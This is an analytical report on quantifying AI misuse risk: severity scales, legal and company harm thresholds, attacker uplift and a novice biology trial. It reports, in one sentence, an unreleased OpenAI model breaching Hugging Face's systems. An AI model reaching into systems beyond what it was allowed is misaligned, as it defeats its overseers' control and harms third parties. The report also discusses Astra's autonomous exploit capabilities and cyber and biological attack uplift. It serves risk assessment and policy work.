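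These are reasons for putting the inputs into bands, but not for combining them into a single rating. An assessor could keep the bands and multiply their limits instead. The first scenario's cell covers 70 to 40,000 expected deaths, and the second's covers 350 to 500,000. These ranges overlap, so an assessor can't tell from the bands alone which risk is larger, even though ratings of 7 and 6 imply a ranking.

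The framework's report card shows the highest rating among the scenarios in each group, so that milder scenarios do not lower the group's rating. This is sensible as a warning, but a group with one scenario rated 7 looks the same as a group with thirty. To see how many scenarios there are, readers need the separate table that counts them by likelihood and severity.

### Catastrophic and severe harm in law and company policy

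Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly drawn one line instead of several. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (reproduced by the AI policy archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

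New York first drew a different line. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, used the term "critical harm" for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" and uses California's figures. It also doesn't count falls in the value of company shares as damage.

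California also lowered its figure. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a State Assembly committee analysed, set the line at more than 100 people. In both states the number of people fell by half while the damage threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the damage equated with one casualty doubled from about $10 million to about $20 million.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, uses "severe harm" for risks that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and notes that the two frameworks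 may define catastrophic risk differently.

The table places each line on the six-level scale and gives an example of an attack that would fall just below it.

| Line | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Level by deaths | Level by damage | An attack just below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 2 | 2 | 45 deaths and $900 million |
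| "Critical harm" in New York's original act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | 2 | 2 | 95 deaths and $900 million |
| "Severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 3 | 4, or 3 if level 4 should start at $400 billion | 900 deaths and $90 billion |

Frameworks use similar words for very different amounts of harm. A "catastrophic" incident under California law can be far smaller than a "severe" one in the Preparedness Framework. For example, an attack that killed 900 people and caused $90 billion of damage would be far above California's threshold but below the Preparedness Framework's. A "globally catastrophic" outcome on the six-level scale starts at ten million times California's number of deaths.

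The state definitions also depend on what the AI system does. For weapons, the model must give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyber attack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The definition would therefore seem to exclude a cyber attack that caused $50 billion in damage if a criminal gang directed the AI system through every stage. It would also seem to exclude a thousand separate frauds of $5 million each, since no single incident reaches $1 billion. This is a serious gap for using the legal definition as the top event of a misuse model, because AI may do much of its harm by making ordinary attacks more common.

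Both states also set a lower line for some events. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if either results in death or injury. California allows 15 days for the report and New York 72 hours. But this lower line does not cover ordinary misuse by a customer, because other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a model-assisted attack that killed 40 people.

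A single line makes sense in a law, since a developer needs to know whether it has to act, but it is less useful for comparing safeguards. An analyst who needs to apply the law and compare safeguards can make the legal line a boundary between two levels. On the current six levels, 50 deaths falls in the middle of level 2. If P(S ≥ 2) is 0.02 and P(S ≥ 3) is 0.001, the probability of more than 50 deaths could be anywhere between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 20. Splitting level 2 at 50 deaths would let the analyst estimate that probability directly.

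### Harms that are hard to rank

A multi-state top event requires all outcomes to be ranked by severity, with ties allowed. Two attacks are easy to rank if one causes at least as much harm of every kind as the other. They are harder to rank if one causes more deaths and the other more injuries, because the ranking then depends on how much a death matters relative to an injury.

Suppose one attack kills 10 people and injures nobody, while another seriously injures 60 and kills nobody. Only the second crosses California's line, because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death. The six-level scale has no row for injuries, so it puts the first attack at level 1 and the second at level 0. If a serious injury counts as a fraction *w* of a death, the second attack is worse when 60*w* is greater than 10, or *w* is more than one-sixth. People can reasonably disagree about *w*, but an analyst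 who leaves it out still chooses a value, which is 1 under California's definition and in effect 0 on the six-level scale.

Giving each outcome the highest level it reaches on any row avoids exchange rates, but it doesn't add different harms together. For example, an attack with 600 deaths and $6 billion of damage is at level 2 on both rows. At $10 million per death, the deaths are equivalent to another $6 billion, and the total of $12 billion belongs in level 3.

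Another option is to keep separate scales, with one set of exceedance probabilities for deaths and another for damage. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly group scenarios under six kinds of societal harm, such as the failure of critical infrastructure and the breakdown of governance. They warn that a single figure for a whole system loses information about how different risks affect society. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues measure only economic damage in dollars, which works well within one field but doesn't allow a cyber attack to be compared with a biological one.

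Reversible and irreversible losses are also difficult to rank, because two attacks may each cause $10 billion of damage when only one of them can be undone. A company can restore its computer systems from backups, but nobody can restore an extinct species. The six-level scale deals with this only through examples, placing the destruction of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest at level 1 and a runaway climate tipping point at level 5. For jobs, the scale accounts for duration by counting only people who are out of work for a year or more.

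One of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which risks to track most closely is that the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A sudden but repairable loss therefore meets this criterion just as a permanent one does. An analyst who cares about permanence could move irreversible outcomes up a level, but recording permanence separately would be clearer, because readers who disagree about its importance could still use the rest of the estimate.

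### A limit for each level

Once the levels are in place, a regulator or developer can set a limit for each:

P(S ≥ k) ≤ Lₖ for k = 1, 2, …, m

The limits become stricter as k rises. On a graph of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, they form a staircase that the curve has to stay below.

Each limit should cap the probability of harm at level k or worse, not at level k alone. Otherwise, a change that turned some level 2 outcomes into level 3 outcomes would lower P(S = 2), and the model could then meet the level 2 limit even though it had become more dangerous.

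Aviation regulators require failures with worse effects to be rarer. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's strictest limit, which covers failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. These must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

The principle suits AI misuse, but the unit is harder to choose. A flight hour is a natural measure of exposure for an aircraft, while for an AI model the unit could be a conversation, a user or a year of operation, and the choice greatly affects how much risk the limit allows. If a model had a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A limit per year avoids this, but if it applies to each model separately, ten models that each just meet it could together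 produce ten times the risk. A limit for AI misuse therefore has to specify the period and the models it covers.

A developer would also have difficulty showing that misuse of its model will cause a level 5 outcome less than once in a million years. Aircraft makers can test parts and calculate how often independent backups will fail together, but developers have no comparable method.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also uses tiers. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define tiers of systemic risk, explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. If a risk is not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

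According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have to define these tiers in advance and base them on what a model can do. The tiers don't measure how severe the harm would be. OpenAI's tiers for cyber attacks, for example, describe how much a model can help an attacker or do by itself, but don't include a number of deaths or a probability. A model in one tier could contribute to anything from a short outage to a national emergency. Developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

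An aviation limit sets a maximum probability for an outcome, and engineers decide how to meet it. The Code instead specifies the response to a capability and leaves developers to estimate the probability of each outcome. This is easier to apply before release, because a developer can test a model's capabilities but can't observe the harm it will do. However, two developers could put their models in equivalent tiers, add equivalent safeguards and still accept very different chances of a mass-casualty attack. To prevent that, each tier would also need a limit on P(S ≥ k) and a risk model that connects the capability to the harm.

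### One limit on expected harm

The alternative is a single limit on expected harm. To compare the two, suppose that outcomes at levels 1, 2 and 3 cause exactly 1, 100 and 10,000 deaths, and that a regulator sets these invented limits:

P(S ≥ 1) ≤ 0.1 per year

P(S ≥ 2) ≤ 0.001 per year

P(S ≥ 3) ≤ 0.00001 per year

A model that is exactly at all three limits has a 0.099 chance of level 1, a 0.00099 chance of level 2 and a 0.00001 chance of level 3, assuming at most one incident a year. Its expected harm is

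(0.099 × 1) + (0.00099 × 100) + (0.00001 × 10,000) = 0.298 deaths per year

No model that meets the three limits can have a higher figure, so limits on every level also limit expected harm. But a limit on expected harm does not ensure that a model meets the limit on each level. Suppose the regulator instead sets a single limit of 0.298 expected deaths a year.

| Model | P(S = 1) | P(S = 2) | P(S = 3) | Expected deaths per year | Within the single limit? | Within all three level limits? |
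|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.20 | Yes | No, level 3 is too likely |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes | No, level 1 is too likely |

Models B and C have the same expected harm, which is the problem Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by consequence. With the single limit, a developer could offset a greater chance of the worst outcome by preventing small harms. This would be acceptable to someone who thinks 10,000 deaths at once are exactly 10,000 times as bad as one death, but someone who thinks a disaster on that scale does additional damage, for instance by overwhelming hospitals, would want the separate limit on level 3.

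The single limit does have the advantages of needing only one politically difficult number and having no sharp boundaries. Under the level limits, a small change in an outcome's estimated death toll can move it into a stricter level and decide whether a model passes. A model can also fail the level limits despite having less expected harm than one that passes. For example, model C fails with 0.20 expected deaths, but model A would pass with 0.298 if it were at all three limits.

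The weakness of the single limit is that it requires an estimate of the average harm within each band, including the top one, where the evidence is thinnest. If level 3 outcomes killed 50,000 people on average instead of 10,000, model B's expected harm would rise from 0.20 to 1.0 deaths a year, but its probability of reaching level 3 and the result of the level 3 test would stay the same.

A regulator could combine the two by setting one limit on expected harm and a separate one on the probability of the worst levels. A developer could then still offset one small harm by reducing another, but could not offset a greater chance of catastrophe by preventing minor fraud. Murray and colleagues envisage risk models that produce both kinds of statement, such as whether expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion, and the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds a chosen amount. A safety case could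 use either kind as its limit.

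## Partial and decisive help to an attacker

Severity levels measure how much harm an attack does, and a separate scale measures how much an AI system helped the attacker. The two are easy to confuse because the most alarming scenarios score high on both.

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a teenager who can't write code uses a chatbot to break into a local shop's booking system and causes $50,000 of damage. The teenager could not have done it alone, so the help was decisive, but the damage is far below the $10 million threshold for level 1 of the six-level scale. In the second, a well-funded team of biologists already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills 5 million people, and an AI system raises that chance to 1.5 in 1,000. The help is only partial, but the epidemic would be at level 5.

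If the teenager's attempt had a 50% chance of success, the AI system added $25,000 of expected damage. In the biologists' case it added 0.0005 × 5,000,000 = 2,500 expected deaths, or $25 billion at $10 million per death. An analyst who ranked the cases by how much the AI helped would put the teenager first, although the AI added a million times more expected harm in the biologists' case.

### Where uplift belongs in the tree

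Uplift is a state of the attacker. In a fault tree it is an intermediate event, because it happens before any harm and doesn't always lead to harm. Some people will get dangerous help and never use it, and others will attack without any. If U is 0 for no uplift, 1 for partial uplift and 2 for decisive uplift, its connection to harm is

P(S ≥ k) = Σ P(U = u) × P(S ≥ k | U = u), summed over u = 0, 1, 2

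The second factor covers everything the AI system doesn't supply, such as materials, luck and the defenders' response.

Uplift is the top event only if the analyst chooses to end the tree there. This can be sensible for a test before release, but the tree then gives only the probability that an attacker gets help. That probability can't be compared with a limit on P(S ≥ k) until someone builds the rest of the tree.

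### Defining partial and decisive uplift

Consider an attack in which every one of n steps must succeed. The attacker passes step i with probability pᵢ without AI and qᵢ with it. Uplift is decisive if the attack was impossible without AI and is possible with it:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = 0

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ > 0

Uplift is partial if AI makes at least one step faster, cheaper or more likely to succeed but does not turn an impossible attack into a possible one. Other steps remain that the attacker may fail or cannot complete at all.

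Under these definitions, decisive help doesn't guarantee success, and partial help can be large. Help that raises an attacker's chance of success from 0 to 1% is decisive, while help that raises it from 1% to 60% is partial. If an attacker faces two impassable steps and AI removes only one, the help is partial and the chance of success is still zero.

An attack's chance of success is rarely exactly zero, so an analyst needs a cutoff below which an attack counts as impossible, such as one in a million per attempt. The label "decisive" then means little near the cutoff, where help that raises the chance of success only slightly can qualify.

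Whether help is decisive also depends on what else the attacker has. Suppose a group lacks both expertise and materials. If it gets the materials from a supplier and then the expertise from a chatbot, the chatbot's help is decisive. If it goes to the chatbot first, the same answers are only partial help, and the supplier's help is decisive. A developer therefore can't establish whether a model's help is decisive by testing the model alone.

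### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

AI can also change how many attacks people attempt and whom they attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation SaferAI, divides uplift into three types. Efficacy uplift makes an attack more likely to succeed, volume uplift lets people launch more attacks, and target uplift makes them better able to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims.

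Each type changes a different part of their risk model. Suppose that 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. This gives an expected 4 successful attacks and $4 million of damage a year. The table shows what happens when AI increases one factor by 50%.

| Type of uplift | Part of the model it changes | Successful attacks per year | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
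|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Efficacy | Chance of success | 6 | $1 million | $6 million |
| Volume | Number of attackers or attempts per attacker | 6 | $1 million | $6 million |
| Target | Damage per success | 4 | $1.5 million | $6 million |

Together, the three increases would multiply expected damage by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Each increase alone would have the same effect on expected damage, but their effects on severity would differ. If a severity level started at $1.2 million, only target uplift would produce attacks that reached it.

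Target uplift may also lower the chance of success, because valuable victims are often harder to attack. If the groups moved to victims worth $3 million each and succeeded only 1% of the time, expected damage would again be $6 million. Someone tracking only the success rate would see it halve and might conclude that the attackers had become less dangerous.

The types of uplift overlap in a model with several severity levels. In the extortion example, suppose AI raises the chance of spreading through the network from 0.30 to 0.45. This is efficacy uplift, but it makes break-ins more severe without making them more frequent. P(S ≥ 1) stays at 0.10, while P(S ≥ 2) rises from 0.03 to 0.045 and P(S ≥ 3) rises from 0.006 to 0.009. Decisive uplift can also appear as volume uplift, since people who could not attack before may become attackers.

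### How partial help adds up over five steps

Murray and colleagues break each cyber attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. When an attack needs many steps, modest help with all of them can matter more than complete help with one.

If an attack has five independent steps, each with a success probability of 0.30, it succeeds with probability 0.30⁵ = 0.00243, or about once in 410 attempts.

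| Help from AI | Calculation | Chance of overall success | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30⁵ | 0.0024 | 1 |
| One step becomes certain | 1 × 0.30⁴ | 0.0081 | 3.3 times |
| Every step rises to 0.45 | 0.45⁵ | 0.0185 | 7.6 times |
| Half of attackers reach 0.60 on every step and half stay at 0.30 | (0.60⁵ + 0.30⁵) / 2 | 0.0401 | 16.5 times |

Raising the probability of success at each of the five steps by half multiplies the overall probability by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. To have a larger effect by making individual steps certain to succeed, AI would have to do so for at least two of the five. A developer who tested only whether a model could complete any single step by itself would miss this effect. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks that measure capabilities in isolation, because interactions between capabilities can affect the real risk.

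In the last row, the average success rate per step is 0.45, the same as in the row above, but the overall chance of success is 2.2 times as high. The attackers who reach 0.60 account for 97% of the successes. When success rates are raised to the fifth power, a rate above the average adds much more to the overall chance than a rate equally far below it subtracts. An estimate based on the average therefore misses most of the danger when AI helps some people a lot and others not at all. Trials of AI assistance would need to report how the benefit varied between participants as well as the average.

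#### What independence assumes

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given attacker, passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next. In the mixed group, this holds for each attacker but not for the group. 45% of the group pass the first step, but 58% of those who pass the first four steps pass the fifth, because nearly all the attackers left by then are those with the better odds.

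Dependence between steps can also make the effect of AI much smaller. If all five steps needed the same skill, so that an attacker passed either all of them or none, the overall chance of success would be 0.30 without AI and 0.45 with it, a multiple of 1.5 instead of 7.6. An analyst who isn't sure how the steps are related should therefore treat 7.6 as one possible answer, not a general rule about five-step attacks.

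If the attacker gets three independent tries at each step, the chance of passing a step is 1 − 0.70³ = 0.657 without AI and 1 − 0.55³ = 0.834 with it. AI then raises the chance of overall success from 0.12 to 0.40. The multiple falls to 3.3, but the increase in the chance of success is 0.28, compared with 0.016 when the attacker has only one try. A multiple on its own can therefore make help look less important when it actually leads to more successful attacks.

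#### When one step blocks everything

If one of the five steps has a success probability of zero and AI doesn't change that, the product stays zero however much AI improves the other four, so partial help doesn't improve the attacker's chance of success. This is the best argument for protecting a single bottleneck, such as access to a tightly controlled material.

The argument holds only under three demanding conditions. The step must belong to every minimal cut set, or the attacker can take another route. The attacker must have no other way to get past the step, such as hiring someone. The earlier steps must do no harm by themselves. In the extortion example, perfect backups make level 3 impossible, but help with breaking in still leads to more level 1 and level 2 attacks. Partial help can therefore be worthless for the worst level of harm but valuable for milder ones.

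The step must also stay impassable. Suppose AI has raised the chance of success at each of the other four steps from 0.30 to 0.45, and a better model or a new supplier later raises the blocked step from zero to 0.30. The attack's overall chance of success then rises from zero to 0.0123. It would have risen to only 0.0024 if the other steps had stayed at 0.30, so the earlier help, which had no effect at the time, made the attack about five times as likely to succeed once the step was no longer blocked.

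A nearly impassable step gives weaker protection than an impassable one. If an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it, raising the chance of passing each of the other four steps from 0.30 to 0.45 still multiplies the chance of overall success by about five, from 8 in a million to 41 in a million. Whether that increase matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

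### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

AI companies grade uplift differently. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report on the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company classes a model's capability as High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and as Critical if it could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

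OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two capabilities, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical for cyber attacks. The first is finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and developing working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

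OpenAI published that statement on 7 August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had Critical capability, only that the chance was too large to ignore. It therefore tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements.

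By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a benchmark for developing exploits from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), after planning tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

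High and Critical do not correspond to partial and decisive uplift, because whether a pathway is "existing" or "new" depends on what anyone in the world could do before, while decisive uplift depends on what one particular attacker could do before. A Critical model whose safeguards failed might give decisive uplift to a hobbyist but only partial uplift to a state agency that already finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems. A High model could also give a novice decisive uplift by letting them use a method that criminals have used for years.

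The cyber thresholds also depend heavily on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, objects that the High cyber threshold requires "automating", even though AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it automates their work. The five-step attack supports this objection, because overall success becomes 7.6 times as likely without AI making any step certain or carrying out the whole attack. The critique also said that the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but Astra has since reached it.

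OpenAI's levels may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. The decision followed the first findings about Astra and a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known kinds if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. "Significantly help" covers both partial and decisive uplift.

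Anthropic rewrote the novel threshold in May 2026. The table compares the February wording, from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), with the wording in version 3.4.

| | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
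| Help | Significant help | Doing what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Compared with | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The July threshold requires more help from the model than the February one did, but less possible harm. Suppose a model triples a team's chance of success by speeding up many parts of the work, but the team still needs a leading specialist. That model could meet the February threshold if the possible harm were large enough, but not the July one. A model that fully replaced the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the July threshold but not the February one.

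Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that the change makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, notes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only substitution for scarce expertise. He is right that the wording is narrower in this respect. The clarification may reflect what Anthropic always meant, but the same model can meet the threshold under one version and not the other.

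The new wording, which refers to replacing the expertise that is "currently the primary barrier", seems close to decisive uplift but also covers some partial uplift. A model that replaces a specialist gives decisive uplift to a team that no specialist would join, but only partial uplift to a team that could have recruited one, because that team already had some chance of success.

Comparing every model with a fixed 2023 baseline is clearly better than comparing each one only with the model before it, which could let a series of small increases escape notice. Four releases that each multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.3 would together multiply it by almost 2.9, even if none looked alarming by itself.

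### Do the thresholds form one scale?

The definitions of Anthropic's two thresholds don't ensure that they form an ordered scale, where anything that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. For example, a specialised design tool might replace a leading expert for a team of trained biologists but be useless to an undergraduate who couldn't operate it. That tool would meet the novel threshold but not the non-novel one.

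General-purpose models will probably reach the thresholds in the expected order, since a model that can replace a leading specialist should also be able to help a beginner with a simpler task. But this prediction could be wrong. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and it stopped promising to define tests for the next level before models reached it.

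The difficulty is that the thresholds vary several things at once. Moving from Anthropic's non-novel threshold to its novel one changes the attacker from a beginner to a well-funded team, the weapon from known to new, and the harm from catastrophic to at least the scale of COVID-19. OpenAI's two levels differ mainly in whether a pathway is new, though its cyber thresholds also depend on autonomy. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework defines cyber risk as significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers or significantly increasing the potential impact of their operations. Two models could therefore fit the definition while posing different risks, one by enabling more people to attack and the other by increasing the harm attackers can do.

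As a result, a model that crosses only the lower threshold can be more dangerous than one that crosses the higher threshold. Suppose model A helps 1,000 beginners, raising each one's yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. It adds 900 expected deaths a year. Model B helps five well-funded teams, raising each one's yearly chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. It adds 450 expected deaths a year. If model B instead raised each team's chance to 1 in 10,000, it would add 4,950 and be much more dangerous than model A. The thresholds alone don't determine which model is more dangerous, because that depends on the number of attackers and their chances of success.

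People who treat uplift and harm as one scale are also more likely to hope that small attacks will give warning of large ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of models that a company can withdraw is relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably happen first and someone will notice it. This is plausible for fraud or simple hacking, where many people of varying skill make many attempts. The argument is much less reassuring about a well-funded team working on a pandemic weapon, because the team's first visible attack could also be its worst.

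An analyst can avoid these problems by recording uplift separately for each type of attacker and attack. For example, a model might give novices decisive uplift towards a simple network intrusion, skilled criminals partial uplift and states none, with a different pattern for biological weapons. Each entry can then have its own number of attackers and exceedance probabilities. OpenAI's tests of Astra provide only some of the information for the cyber entries. They show what the model can do without human guidance, but not how much more a hobbyist would gain from it than a criminal gang with its own experts.

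## What trials show about partial help

To measure how much AI helps a particular kind of attacker, researchers need trials in which similar people attempt the same work with and without AI. They cannot run such trials on real attacks, so they use harmless laboratory tasks, difficult questions or written plans.

### The Active Site trial

The research group Active Site ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could use ordinary websites, including YouTube. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic,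 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that model parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on the design but had no authority over the design.

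Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome, whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The P value was 0.759, which means if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. This yes-or-no measure showed no sign that AI helped.

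The researchers had also planned to compare the groups on each task separately and on a partial "milestone" for each task. The table leaves out the preliminary skills task, which most people in both groups passed.

| Task | Reached milestone, internet | Reached milestone, AI | Completed, internet | Completed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
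| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

The AI group was ahead in most of these comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The strongest evidence for a real effect comes from cell culture, where the P value for completion was 0.059 and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in completion was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance created by random assignment, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

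In the AI group, more people completed the virus production task than reached its milestone. The milestone measured something different from the final test, and the researchers had also cut the threshold for completion to a fifth of its original level, before they knew which participants were in which group. Participants could therefore complete the task without reaching the milestone. The same lack of nesting makes separately built fault trees disagree.

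### Why an endpoint near 5% can miss a real effect

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people finished them that a trial of this size could easily miss a large improvement.

Suppose that 6% of novices finish with the internet alone, that AI doubles this to 12%, and that each group has 76 people. On average, four or five people finish in one group and about nine in the other. The difference between the two rates varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of

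√[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 76] = 0.046

In a test that looks only for improvement, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is about 0.076. The true difference is only 0.06, so the trial detects an improvement only if the AI group does better than its average by luck. A trial like this would therefore detect a real doubling only about 36% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, each group would need about 390 people.

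The same improvement is easier to detect at a step that about half of people pass. Doubling a 6% chance of success multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.1. If AI multiplied the odds by the same amount at a step that 50% of the internet group passed, 68% of the AI group would pass, and a trial of the same 152 people would detect the difference about 74% of the time.

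Hong and colleagues calculated from the completion rate in the internet group that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A null result isn't evidence of an effect, even when the trial had a low chance of detecting one. If AI doubled the chance of completion, the AI group would have a lower completion rate than the internet group in fewer than one in ten such trials. The result is therefore some evidence against a doubling, though it doesn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

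### Measuring how far people got

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step each participant reached, so that they could use the information from people who didn't finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the steps, all except the last step of DNA assembly.

They analysed these results with ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no natural unit. Reaching step 4 is better than reaching step 2, but nobody can say that it is twice as good. The method considers the odds of reaching each step or a later one, and assumes that AI multiplies those odds by the same number throughout:

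odds of reaching step *j* or later with AI = OR × odds of reaching step *j* or later without AI

The multiplier, OR, is the odds ratio, and a value of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The probabilities behind these odds have the same form as the exceedance probabilities P(S ≥ k), with steps in place of severity levels. The table shows what an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean at three invented steps.

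| Step | Chance without AI | Odds without AI | Odds with AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 4 | 6 | 86% |
| Middle | 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Last | 6% | 0.064 | 0.096 | 8.7% |

The same odds ratio can therefore mean that ten more people in a hundred succeed at one step and fewer than three more at another. It also differs from a ratio of probabilities, although the two are close when success is rare.

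For each of the four tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that the odds ratio was above 1, given their data and model. The estimates ranged from 81% to 96%, so AI probably helped people progress, but these probabilities don't measure how much it helped. At the low end, there is about a one in five chance that AI made no difference or slowed people down.

#### How much weight the steps can bear

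The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few more people making a good start would put the AI group ahead at several steps in a row. If AI had no effect, the chance of the AI group leading at 21 or more steps would therefore be higher than the roughly five in a million expected for independent steps.

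Some of the steps were also easy to complete. Four only required participants to report that they had started a task, and another three only required them to request materials, even the wrong ones. People with a chatbot may simply have felt more confident about starting. In DNA assembly, the AI group made its first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

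The assumption of a single odds ratio per task is also doubtful for DNA assembly, where the AI group was ahead at the earlier steps but behind at the last. A single ratio averages the gain and the loss, although the last step matters most to someone interested in dangerous outcomes.

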